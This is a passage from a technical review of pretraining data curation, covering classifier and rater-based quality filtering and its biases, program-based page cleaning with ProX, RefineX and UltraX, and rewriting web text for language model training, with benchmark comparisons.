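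Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but with OpenWebMath as the trusted set it dropped at the strictest cut-offs, probably because the selected text had become too specialised. Loss on the trusted set fell and then rose for every trusted set except ARC-Easy, where it kept falling. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

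If a model matched its training text perfectly, its loss on the trusted set would be a fixed amount plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the training text's distribution is from the trusted set's. A small model is far from perfect, so its loss is only a rough guide to that distance. For more direct evidence, the team sorted KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth also improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not, so the classifier had picked out the part of KnowledgePile most useful for that benchmark.

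When OpenOrca was the trusted set, models trained on text chosen by importance sampling predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but did worse on the benchmark.

Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered text can beat the trusted set itself. OpenOrca is too small to train on without repetition, so they used it to select the top 20% of the web corpus and treated that selection as a new, much larger trusted set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its reference, and a model trained on that classifier's top 1% reached 53.8%. Because the larger trusted set was only loosely filtered web text, the result may show only that a strict filter beats a loose one, and it doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully edited text.

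### Is the filter removing noise?

The paper's new title suggests that filtering works mainly by removing bad text. To study a clear scale from bad to good text, the team built corpora in which they shuffled the tokens of a known share of documents. They propose that one corpus is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. This can happen because real training is imperfect, and a model may learn more from clean examples even if it is tested on messy ones.

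The scrambled corpora mostly passed this test. Models trained on cleaner mixtures also did better on dirtier ones, except for a model that had seen no scrambled text. Corpora ranked by the OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When the team trained models on separate bands of scores, training on pages with middling scores worked better than training on the bottom 30% or the top 5%. The model trained on middling pages predicted the top 5% better than the model trained on the top 5% did, perhaps because the middling pages were more varied.

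This test of quality is demanding because the scrambled corpora cover the same subjects and differ only in noise, while a classifier's score bands also differ in subject and style. A model trained on science pages may predict shopping pages badly even if the science pages are better written. The test shows that the score doesn't measure cleanliness alone, but it could still partly reflect cleanliness.

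Removing noise also can't easily explain why accuracy kept rising at very strict cut-offs, where most of the discarded pages were presumably readable. At these cut-offs, the filter probably selects text that resembles the benchmark. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that classifier-based filtering is best seen as a way to align training text with evaluations. Their evidence comes mostly from small models and ARC-Easy, so it is uncertain how much each effect contributes in a large model.

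The classifier can also learn an irrelevant difference between the two sets. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so its classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Removing the long documents from OpenOrca did not fix this, but training the classifier on web pages of similar length did.

### Raters that copy a judge

The ratio formula doesn't apply to raters such as FineWeb-Edu's, which learn to predict the scores a large model would give instead of learning to distinguish between two sets of text. Those scores don't directly depend on how rare a kind of page is, and there is no trusted set for the selected text to diverge from.

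The gap between prediction and benchmark scores also appears in *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), which trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each. Selecting text with the FineWeb-Edu rater raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 54.2, but worsened perplexity on held-out web text from 12.1 to 14.7. By contrast, when Wettig and colleagues sampled text by QuRating's writing-style scores, perplexity was 8.90, slightly better than for random text, but there was almost no benchmark gain.

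*Organize the Web* also tested how much of the gain comes from favouring certain kinds of page. The team sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and comment sections. They measured the mix of topics and formats that each filter selected, then drew pages at random in the same proportions, ignoring the quality scores.

| Text used for training | FineWeb-Edu rater | DCLM classifier |
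|---|---|---|
| Unselected text | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| Random pages in the filter's mix of topics and formats | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Pages the filter selected | 54.2 | 55.1 |

The mix of topics and formats alone reproduced 84% of the FineWeb-Edu rater's gain but only 35% of the DCLM classifier's. This suggests that FineWeb-Edu's "educational value" largely reflects a preference for certain topics and formats. But the rater also helped within a fixed mix. When the team chose a mix to suit two benchmarks, models trained on random pages from it scored 54.6, and models trained on pages the rater picked within the same mix scored 56.2.

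Raters also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing their information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's rater rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its five-point scale, and scores from two similar Nvidia raters rose more. At a cut-off of 3, the new style moved roughly 5 to 7% of pages from rejection to acceptance for each of the three raters. Some of this increase may be deserved, because a clearer layout can make a page better for teaching, and the model may have removed clutter or added information despite its instructions.

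Some of the error comes from the judge. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to mark 100 of the pages using the same prompt as the judge, Llama 3.1 70B. The students' marks averaged 0.77 points lower than the judge's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. Wettig and colleagues found another kind of mistake in QuRating, where the judge gave high scores for educational value to some pages that were about schools and universities but taught the reader nothing.

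### What raters favour and remove

Different quality filters select different pages. Penedo and colleagues found that education, history and politics make up a much larger share of the pages selected by FineWeb-Edu's rater than of the original corpus, while business, entertainment and travel make up a smaller share. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports that the DCLM classifier favours question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that only 368 websites appeared in both filters' top 1,000 in one Common Crawl snapshot.

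These preferences also affect whose writing reaches the model. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with pages describing their creators, and used them to study ten older filters for quality and language. Some of the quality classifiers acted like topic filters. A common set of hand-written rules also affected topics unevenly, removing 47% of the sampled pages from a group of fashion sites but only 19% from a group of legal sites.

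Wettig and colleagues ran QuRating on the same collection, sampling 10% of the pages at a temperature of 2. If the scoring had no bias for or against a group, about 10% of that group's pages would remain.

| Criterion | Kept more often | Kept less often |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | Sites about research and universities: 16% | Fashion sites: 6% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellows: 22% | Quilters: 6% |
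| Writing style | Art therapists: 17% | YouTubers: 8% |

Some of these differences follow from the criterion, since a postdoctoral fellow's website probably requires more expertise than a quilter's. Differences between world regions were smaller, with 8% to 13% of pages kept. Overall, QuRating was slightly more balanced than the older filters, but keeping only the top-scoring pages instead of sampling made the differences much larger. Its scores also favoured English Wikipedia articles over those in other languages, although the judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore language.

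*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on web documents. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, than the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so a formal reference set doesn't always produce the expected bias against African American Language. An automatic detector labelled 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2 as African American Language, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu.

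The exact figures are uncertain. The detector was trained on Twitter posts, and when annotators who speak African American Language checked texts it had identified in another corpus, they found features of the variety in fewer than half. In the comparison of filters, the African American Language documents were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect filters that respond to length. A 200-fold difference between the two corpora is still hard to dismiss, although a corpus of educational pages would naturally contain less everyday speech.

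*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a separate problem with toxicity filters, which disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. All these audits count the documents or sentences that filters remove, but don't measure how removing them affects a trained model.

### Why a score tuned to benchmarks can still be useful

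A score can be useful without measuring quality in general. Developers want models that can do particular tasks, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that it makes little sense to rank a proof, a poem and a news article without a stated purpose. Researchers already revise their filters after seeing benchmark results, so stating the target at least makes that choice visible. Different targets need different text. In *Organize the Web*, the best mix for MMLU, which tests academic knowledge, contained much more science, while the best mix for HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, favoured tutorials and pages about hobbies and fashion.

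*Language Models Improve* scores documents with a benchmark-matching method called BETR. BETR ranks 10 million web documents by their similarity to each of the benchmarks' training questions, and a document's score depends on its best rank across all the questions. A small classifier then learns to recognise the top 10% and scores the rest of the corpus.

Across more than 500 training runs, BETR needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than strong existing filters to reach the same average score on its ten target benchmarks. In the earlier comparison it scored lower on 39 other benchmarks, so the team made those 39 the target and used the original ten for evaluation. A 7-billion-parameter model then scored 65.0 on the ten, against 64.8 with the DCLM classifier, and matched the classifier on the 39. On a second corpus it scored 66.6 against 65.9. These differences are small, but they show that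 targeting a broad set of tasks need not harm performance on others. Targeting one to five benchmarks gave little improvement on unseen tasks, and the gains grew as the team added more.

The way the score uses the benchmarks also matters. The team trained an ordinary classifier to separate benchmark questions from web pages, and it was 99.5% accurate because the two look so different. But selecting text with it gave an average of only 59.7, compared with 62.3 for BETR in the same small-scale test, which shows that a classifier can separate two sets almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to useful training text.

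These results support using benchmark-tuned scores when the benchmarks cover the model's intended uses, although Mohri and colleagues question whether filters still help when training uses very large amounts of compute. Deas and colleagues point out that standard language-understanding benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language. Tuning a score to those benchmarks gives no incentive to keep such text, so developers who want a model to understand speakers of African American Language need to add a benchmark that tests this or keep the filter from removing those documents.

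## How can a model clean a document by writing a short program?

Filtering by quality score can only keep or drop whole pages, while program-based cleaning can also edit the pages it keeps. Zhou and colleagues trained models from scratch on text cleaned by their system, ProX, and these models beat models trained on the raw text for every corpus they tried. However, ProX does most of its cleaning by dropping whole documents.

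### Five commands and two small models

| Stage | Command | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Document | `drop_doc()` | Deletes the whole document |
| Document | `keep_doc()` | Passes the document to the next stage |
| Chunk | `remove_lines(line_start, line_end)` | Deletes a range of lines |
| Chunk | `normalize(source_str, target_str)` | Replaces one string with another, or with nothing |
| Chunk | `keep_chunk()` | Leaves the chunk as it is |

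A chunk is a run of consecutive lines totaling up to about 1,500 words, short enough for a small model to read at once. One small model makes the decisions about whole documents, and a second one edits the chunks.

Small models can't write these programs without training, so a large model, Llama-3-70B, first produces training examples. For the document stage, it scores about 51,000 pages from 0 to 5 on educational value (E), using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and on format (F), which is higher for text free of menus, tags and other web-page clutter. A page gets the label `keep_doc()` if E is at least 3, or if E is 2 and F is at least 4. Zhou and colleagues added the second condition because they considered the FineWeb-Edu cut-off too strict, as it keeps less than 9% of FineWeb.

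For the chunk stage, the large model writes about 57,000 example programs using three prompts, one each for navigation bars, web links and footers. The team merges the results, checks the syntax and limits how much a program may remove. They also tried a single prompt for all kinds of noise with the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, but it cut so much that documents often stopped making sense. They kept only its edits to the beginning and end of each document.

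The small models have 0.3, 0.7 or 1.7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues pretrained them on about 26 billion tokens of raw text and then fine-tuned them on the examples. To test them, they compared the small model's decisions with the large model's on held-out pages, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For line edits, TP is the number of lines that both models delete, FP the number only the small model deletes, and FN the number only the large model deletes. F1 was 81 to 84% for document decisions and 75 to 77% for deleted lines. If both models delete the same number of lines, an F1 of 75% means the large model would have kept one in four of the lines the small model deletes. The score leaves out string replacements, which the team found too hard to evaluate.

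### One page, edited step by step

Suppose a crawl returns this page:

```
0  Home > Recipes > Bread | Log in
1  Why does bread dough rise?
2  Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide. Pin it!
3  Gluten, a stretchy network of protein, traps the gas in bubbles.
4  Cooler dough rises faster, as the diagram above shows.
5  Related: 12 loaves to bake this winter
6  (c) 2019 Crumb and Crust | Privacy | Contact us
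```

The document model writes `keep_doc()`, and the chunk model then writes:

```
remove_lines(line_start=0, line_end=0)
normalize(source_str=" Pin it!", target_str="")
remove_lines(line_start=5, line_end=6)
```

The line numbers refer to the original page. A short Python program, the executor, applies the commands and leaves this text:

```
Why does bread dough rise?
Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide.
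Gluten, a stretchy network of protein, traps the gas in bubbles.
Cooler dough rises faster, as the diagram above shows.
```

The program removed the menu, button and footer, but it kept the last sentence, which refers to a diagram that the crawl didn't save and is also false, because cooler dough rises more slowly. The `normalize` command could in principle change "Cooler" to "Warmer". But the small model's training examples only cover removing clutter, and a model with 0.3 billion parameters would be bad at checking facts anyway.

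Running the document model before the chunk model can also lose useful text. If this page had scored 2 for educational value, its menu and footer would probably have kept its format score below 4, and the document model would have learned to drop pages like it. The chunk model could have removed that clutter, but it only processes pages that the document model keeps.

### Why short programs are cheaper and easier to check

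A model that rewrites a page has to generate all of the new text token by token, whereas a ProX program for a chunk of ordinary web text contains 3.7 commands on average. *RefineX* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, found that the output of ProX's line editor was about 3 to 5% as long as its input, compared with 19 to 70% for a large model that returned a cleaned copy of each page. The commands are also simple enough for a small model to write, and a small model needs less compute per token. The total saving is smaller than the output lengths suggest, because the editor still has to read every page.

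Software can check a program before running it and reject any command that has broken syntax or would replace a string the page doesn't contain. Zhou and colleagues found that only 0.04% of document programs and 0.36% of chunk programs failed on general web text. In one failure, the model repeatedly wrote the same `remove_lines` command. In another, it tried to delete a link that wasn't there.

Limiting a model's edits also makes it hard for the model to add false information. Bi and colleagues counted the words in each cleaned text that did not appear in the original. The large model added 6 to 19 new words per 1,000 tokens, even though its instructions allowed only deletions. ProX added at most 0.32.

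A program can run without errors and still clean a document badly. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, ProX cleans a lecturer's staff page, but its command deletes only the first part of a web link and leaves behind a meaningless string of characters. In another, it removes the menus from a trigonometry exercise and keeps the question, but the text has only a notice about viewing the solution, and no deletion can recover the solution itself. Deletion also can't repair text that was damaged before cleaning. Bi and colleagues show a list of physics papers in which parts of some references have run together, and both ProX and RefineX leave the garbled references in place.

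### What document decisions and line edits each add

To separate the effects of the two stages, Zhou and colleagues trained models with 0.7 billion parameters from scratch on about 26 billion tokens of RedPajama-V2 and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. The table also separates ARC-Easy and SciQ, which consist of science questions and improved most, from the other eight benchmarks.

| Training text | All ten | ARC-Easy and SciQ | Other eight |
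|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 42.1 | 55.9 | 38.7 |
| Best single rule set (FineWeb's) | 42.8 | 58.0 | 39.0 |
| Three rule sets combined | 42.3 | 54.6 | 39.3 |
| ProX, document decisions only | 43.5 | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| ProX, document decisions and line edits | 44.6 | 62.7 | 40.1 |

Document decisions raised the two science scores by 4.8 points but the other eight by only 0.5. On those eight, they did no better than the combined rules. This fits how the document model was trained, since the FineWeb-Edu prompt favours pages suitable for teaching schoolchildren. Here too, a quality score selected text that resembles the benchmarks.

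Line edits helped more evenly, adding 2 points on the science tests and 0.9 on the other eight. Document decisions cut the text from 62.5 billion tokens to 19 billion, and line edits then cut it to 16 billion, so whole documents made up more than nine-tenths of what ProX removed. An extra 1.1 points on the average is a good gain from deleting 3 billion tokens of clutter. The table shows one run per method, but the advantage of line edits was about as large at the second-to-last checkpoint, and the model trained on edited text did better despite having to repeat slightly more of it.

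Bi and colleagues later tested ProX's line edits without its document decisions and got a similar result. Line edits raised the average from 41.6 to 42.4 for a model with 750 million parameters, and from 39.6 to 40.6 for one with 350 million.

ProX also did well against other methods of selecting text from C4, including QuRating and MATES, which uses a small model during training to estimate how much each document would help. With 410 million parameters, a model trained on random text averaged 42.7 over eight benchmarks, against 43.5 with QuRating, 44.0 with MATES and 46.2 with ProX. With 1 billion parameters, the scores were 44.7 for random text, 45.8 for MATES and 46.8 for ProX. ProX only chose which documents to keep in this comparison, so the results support its document selection but don't test its editing. Its largest lead over MATES at the smaller size was again on ARC-Easy, at 7.1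 points.

### Gains on text that is already filtered

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on about 50 billion tokens from each of five corpora. They used the smallest refining models for all five and did not train them on new examples for each corpus.

| Corpus | Earlier filtering | Gain from ProX |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | Light processing | +2.0 |
| C4 | Rules | +3.1 |
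| FineWeb | Rules | +2.4 |
| DCLM | Rules and a classifier | +1.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational rater | +0.9 |

The order of the first three probably means little. The full results give a gain of 2.9 on C4, not 3.1, and at the previous checkpoint the gains were 2.6 on RedPajama-V2, 2.4 on C4 and 2.8 on FineWeb. ProX helped less on the two corpora that a model had already filtered, while earlier filtering by rules made no clear difference.

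The gain of 0.9 on FineWeb-Edu is the easiest to explain. ProX keeps every page with an educational score of at least 3, and FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that a similar rater had already given at least 3. If the two raters agreed perfectly, ProX would remove no documents, and only its line edits could help. Those edits added 1.1 points on RedPajama-V2, which is close to the gain on FineWeb-Edu. The DCLM classifier selects a different kind of page, so ProX's document model has more to remove. A team whose model-based filter already favours educational text should therefore expect about one point from ProX, not two or three.

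ProX can still be useful to such a team because it keeps more text. In a comparison on FineWeb, models with 0.7 billion parameters averaged 45.2 with both methods, but FineWeb-Edu kept only 8.6% of the tokens, while ProX kept 28%. FineWeb-Edu did better on ARC-Easy (58.7 to 55.7), and ProX did better on the common-sense test HellaSwag (44.2 to 42.0). With about three times as many unique tokens, the ProX version could support a longer training run before text repeats.

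How much text survives depends partly on the size of the refining model. On RedPajama-V2, the 0.3-billion-parameter refiner kept 23% of the tokens, the 0.7-billion one 26% and the 1.7-billion one 29%. Larger refiners did not produce better models, though. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.0, 46.2 and 45.7 when trained on text from the three refiners, in order of increasing size, compared with 43.3 on raw text. The smallest refiner seems good enough for training runs of this length, and using it reduces the total compute.

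### Learning from edited text instead of written programs

Bi and colleagues thought that ProX's weak point was its training examples. When a large model writes a program directly, it has to choose what to remove and also specify the exact line numbers and strings. Even if the choice is sensible, the command can be wrong, and the small model is then trained on the error. In RefineX, a large model only returns a cleaned copy of the page, and software works out the commands by comparing the copy with the original.

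The large model, Qwen2.5-72B, cleaned nearly 5 million documents in about 12,480 GPU-hours. It was instructed not to correct or rephrase the text, and to keep links relevant to the page's topic, which ProX tends to remove. RefineX then compares each original with its cleaned copy to find a short list of insertions, replacements and deletions that turns the original into the copy, and keeps only the deletions. It converts deleted lines into `remove_lines` commands and deletions within a line into `remove_str(line, del_str)`, which runs only if the string occurs exactly once on that line. A third command, `keep_all()`, leaves the text unchanged.

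Keeping only the deletions can introduce errors. Suppose the large model returns line 2 of the bread page as "Yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and releases carbon dioxide." It has removed the button text but also changed "gives off" to "releases". RefineX compares the two versions with Python's standard comparison tool, which matches the "es" at the end of "gives" and "releases" and so records the change as replacing "giv" with "releas" and deleting " off". When RefineX discards the replacement, the remaining deletions produce "gives carbon dioxide", which is worse than the original.

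To limit such damage, Bi and colleagues discard any example with an insertion or replacement of 20 characters or more, because one that long suggests the large model rewrote the text. They also discard examples with fewer than 10 deleted characters. This left about 2 million examples, which they used to train a refiner with 0.6 billion parameters. Versions with up to 8 billion parameters were only slightly better.

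They then compared the systems by training models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, using the same ten benchmarks as Zhou and colleagues. These are the results for 750 million parameters:

| Starting text | No line edits | ProX line edits | RefineX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw RedPajama-V2 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 42.9 |
| After Gopher's rules | 41.7 | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| After C4's rules | 42.1 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
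| After FineWeb's rules | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| After all three rule sets | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| After ProX's document decisions | not usable | 43.5 | 44.7 |

The missing figure is for a baseline whose scores match the FineWeb row on nine of the ten benchmarks, apparently because of a copying error. The abstract's gains of "2.6%–7.2%" are relative and correspond to roughly 1 to 3 points.

RefineX beat ProX by 0.4 to 1.2 points in all six comparisons in the table, and by 0.4 to 0.8 points in six more with a 350-million-parameter model. Most of these gaps could individually be due to chance, but twelve results in the same direction are fairly convincing. One of the twelve is doubtful, because two of the smaller model's ProX results are identical on every benchmark. The experiments also don't show that better training programs caused the improvement, because RefineX learned from far more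 examples than ProX and read much longer chunks, and either could have helped.

Bi and colleagues also looked at what each system did to individual pages. They took 100,000 pages at each level of DataMan's five-point quality scale and rated them again after editing. This table gives the percentage of pages whose rating rose or fell, and the percentage that ended up with no text at all:

| Rating before | ProX: rose / fell / emptied | RefineX: rose / fell / emptied |
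|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 / 1 / 15 | 42 / 1 / 20 |
| 3 | 22 / 5 / 13 | 41 / 5 / 6 |
| 4 | 8 / 6 / 4 | 13 / 5 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 8 / 0.2 |

RefineX improved many more of the poor and middling pages than ProX. ProX deleted everything on 13% of the pages rated 3, which is a lot for a stage meant to remove clutter. About one in twelve of the pages that already had the top rating of 5 got worse. Some of these drops are probably rating errors, but they suggest leaving the best pages alone.

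The trained RefineX model also did less harm than the deletions it learned from. When applied directly, the large model's deletions lowered the rating of 16% of the pages rated 5, compared with 8% for RefineX. Filtering the examples probably helped, and a small model may learn common patterns such as menus more readily than one-off mistakes such as the missing "off".

### Letting the editor add text

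Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *UltraX* that deletion alone is too restrictive, because repairing a broken passage often means replacing words. UltraX has commands to delete lines, replace strings, add new text, and keep or remove the whole page. Like RefineX, it derives its training programs from a large model's cleaned copies, but it keeps the replacements and insertions. In the bread example, it could learn to replace "gives off" with "releases" as a unit, which at least leaves a correct sentence.

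UltraX also addresses problems in how the earlier systems carry out their edits. ProX's `normalize` command has no line number, so a command to delete a button labelled "Share" could also remove the first word of the instruction "Share the dough between two tins". UltraX gives the line number and includes enough surrounding text to make the match unique. It reads documents in overlapping windows, because ProX's separate chunks can cut a passage in two. It also merges neighbouring edits. Zhao and colleagues say that edits to the same line can interfere with each other in RefineX.

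UltraX was tested by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora, including a version of FineWeb already filtered by ProX's document-level decisions. UltraX had the highest benchmark average on all five, with relative gains above 2% on several. For an average in the forties, a 2% gain is a little under one point, which is about the size of RefineX's improvement over ProX. Unlike RefineX, UltraX can insert new text, so it doesn't guarantee that every word in the cleaned text comes from the original page. Its software can check that an insertion goes in the right place, but not that the inserted text is true.

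## When does rewritten web text beat the original?

Program-based cleaning mostly keeps a page's original wording, while rewriting replaces it. Models trained from scratch on rewritten text alone usually do no better than models trained on good original text, but training on a mix of both often helps. How much it helps depends on the format specified in the rewriting prompt and on which original text is used as the baseline.

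### From changes of style to rescued pages

WRAP, a method from 2024, uses a model to paraphrase web pages in a chosen style, such as Wikipedia prose or questions and answers, then trains on both the originals and the paraphrases. Nemotron-CC, a corpus from later that year, chose prompts based on page quality. It paraphrased poorer pages in Wikipedia style and turned better ones into questions and answers, condensed versions, lists of facts or textbook-like passages. BeyondWeb, a 2025 method from the company DatologyAI, added prompts for summarising a page or continuing it in the same style.

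Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tried to make use of pages that quality filters discard. Their method, REWIRE, presents each page to Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, as a draft written by an AI assistant. The model is prompted to work out the draft's purpose, plan as an expert would, and write an improved version that is no shorter. It may fill gaps from its own knowledge. A classifier then keeps the top 10% of the rewrites, and the training set combines these with the top 10% of the original pages. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages the filter had rejected.

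The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100.

| Model and training tokens | Filtered original text | Rewrites only | Both | Original text from a pool twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 29 billion | 28.9 | 27.0 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion, 56 billion | 36.2 | 31.7 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion, 138 billion | 42.0 | not tested | 44.5 | 42.5 |

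Adding rewrites doubles the number of unique tokens, so each text repeats about twice during training instead of four times. The comparison in the last column removes this advantage, because the larger pool supplies as many unique tokens without rewriting. The mixture beat the larger pool by 2 points at 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion it was half a point behind, until Nguyen and colleagues raised its score to 37.5 by changing the mixture to 60% original text. When they doubled the length of the 7-billion-parameter run, the mixture's lead shrank to 0.5 points. Rescued pages therefore seem to be about as useful as good newly collected pages, or slightly more so. This makes rewriting much more valuable to a team that has run out of good pages than to one that can still collect them.

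### Twelve prompts under the same conditions

These methods used different rewriting models, source pages and training settings, so their published gains don't show which prompt is best. In April 2026, Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compared the prompts under identical conditions. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged the scores over 12 benchmarks. Both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, the FineWeb pages with educational scores of 4 or 5, and the researchers used a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 for rewriting. The scores in this study are much lower than accuracies in other papers and can only be compared with each other.

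| Prompt | Origin | What it asks for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New | A word problem with a step-by-step solution | 15.31 |
| Table | New | A table, then one question and answer about it | 14.83 |
| Question-answer pairs | Nemotron-CC | Up to eight varied questions with answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | New | Questions and answers running from basic to advanced | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | New | Step-by-step instructions | 14.30 |
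| *DCLM, no rewriting* | | | *13.77* |
| Continuation | BeyondWeb | More text in the same style | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrite | REWIRE | A plan, then an improved version | 13.72 |
| Condensed version | Nemotron-CC | A shorter text that keeps the key facts and terms | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia style | Nemotron-CC | A paraphrase in encyclopedic English | 13.14 |
| Fact list | Nemotron-CC | An organised list of facts and figures | 13.11 |
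| Summary | BeyondWeb | A standalone summary | 13.01 |
| *FineWeb-HQ, no rewriting* | | | *11.82* |
| Textbook passage | Nemotron-CC | The page's knowledge restated as in a textbook | 11.81 |

Of the eight older prompts, only question-answer pairs beat DCLM, the best unrewritten corpus in the study. DCLM is a demanding baseline because none of these training mixtures contained any of it. Seven of the eight prompts gained at least 1.2 points over unrewritten FineWeb-HQ, the source of both halves of each mixture. These prompts made FineWeb-HQ more useful, but except with question-answer pairs, a team could have gained more by switching to DCLM.

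Niklaus and colleagues used only the tutorial prompt to test whether rewritten text improves training on DCLM. DCLM pages mixed with tutorials made from DCLM scored 13.69, slightly below DCLM alone. DCLM mixed with tutorials made from FineWeb-HQ scored 14.32, possibly because this mixture added pages DCLM lacked, while the first mostly restated pages already there. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, also found that rewriting helped less when they started from DCLM than from FineWeb-Edu.

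### Source text and mix-in text

Niklaus and colleagues next varied the quality of both the source text, which the model rewrites, and the mix-in text, the original pages that make up the other half of the training set. High-quality text came from FineWeb-HQ, and low-quality text came from FineWeb pages with educational scores of 0 or 1. They used the tutorial prompt for every rewrite.

| | Low-quality mix-in | High-quality mix-in |
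|---|---|---|
| **Low-quality source** | 9.63 | 12.99 |
| **High-quality source** | 13.61 | 14.30 |

Without rewriting, the low-quality text scored 8.83 and the high-quality text 11.82. Rewriting low-quality text and mixing it with more low-quality text improved on the low-quality score by only 0.8 points. Mixing it with high-quality text instead added another 3.4 points.

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the quality of the source matters little if the mix-in is good. The table supports at least as strongly the claim that the quality of the mix-in matters little if the source is good, since a poor mix-in then lowered the score by only 0.7 points. The mixture does badly only when both halves are poor. How much the source matters also depends on the prompt. With a high-quality mix-in, using a poor source instead of a good one lowered the score by 1.3 points for tutorials but by less than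 0.1 for FAQs.

Replacing half of the good text with rewritten poor text raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, which Niklaus and colleagues take as proof that rewriting turns noisy pages into useful ones. But some of the gain may come from adding a wider range of subjects. The good text, FineWeb-HQ, is a narrow selection of educational pages, and it scores lower than the poor pages on the common-sense test HellaSwag. Their tables include no run that mixes good pages with unrewritten poor pages, which would help separate the two effects.

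In *From Data to Device* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 84 billion tokens of educationally weak German web text, with each page recast as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality text.

### Why the mixture needs original text

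Niklaus and colleagues also trained models on rewrites alone, with no mix-in:

| Format | Rewrites only | Half original text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQ | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Original text helped every format, though it made almost no difference to mathematics problems. Without it, only the mathematics problems beat DCLM.

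Even the mixtures scored lower than DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. DCLM scored 9.25 and 7.42, while the mixtures with the four new formats scored about 7.6 and 6.1. Niklaus and colleagues present this as a drawback of rewriting, but the lower scores seem to come mainly from the source text. Unrewritten FineWeb-HQ scored 7.51 and 5.73, no better than the mixtures. When the source and mix-in were both DCLM, the scores were 9.16 and 7.50, almost the same as DCLM's without rewriting.

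Dropping the original text does real damage, however. With rewrites alone, HellaSwag scores fell to between 6.05 and 6.99. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataOrchestra*, found the same problem using REWIRE's prompt, a 4-billion-parameter rewriter and no original text. They compared rewritten pages with the raw RedPajama-V2 corpus the pages came from, so the choice of source can't explain the difference. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

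| Benchmark | Raw text | Rewrites only |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 27.8 | 32.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.6 |
| HellaSwag | 52.6 | 46.3 |
| PIQA | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 44.8 | 45.0 |

The average score hardly changed because gains on knowledge tests offset losses on common-sense tests. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 0.7 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 2.4 at 1.5 billion and 6.3 at 7 billion, so leaving out original text may hurt large models more than experiments on small models show.

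One likely cause is loss of variety. Nguyen and colleagues counted the distinct pairs of neighbouring words in equal-sized samples of text. Original web pages had the most, REWIRE's output came second, and Nemotron-CC's three kinds of rewrite had fewer. Ordinary pages also contain conversation, stories and digressions, which rewriting tends to remove when the prompt asks for clear explanation.

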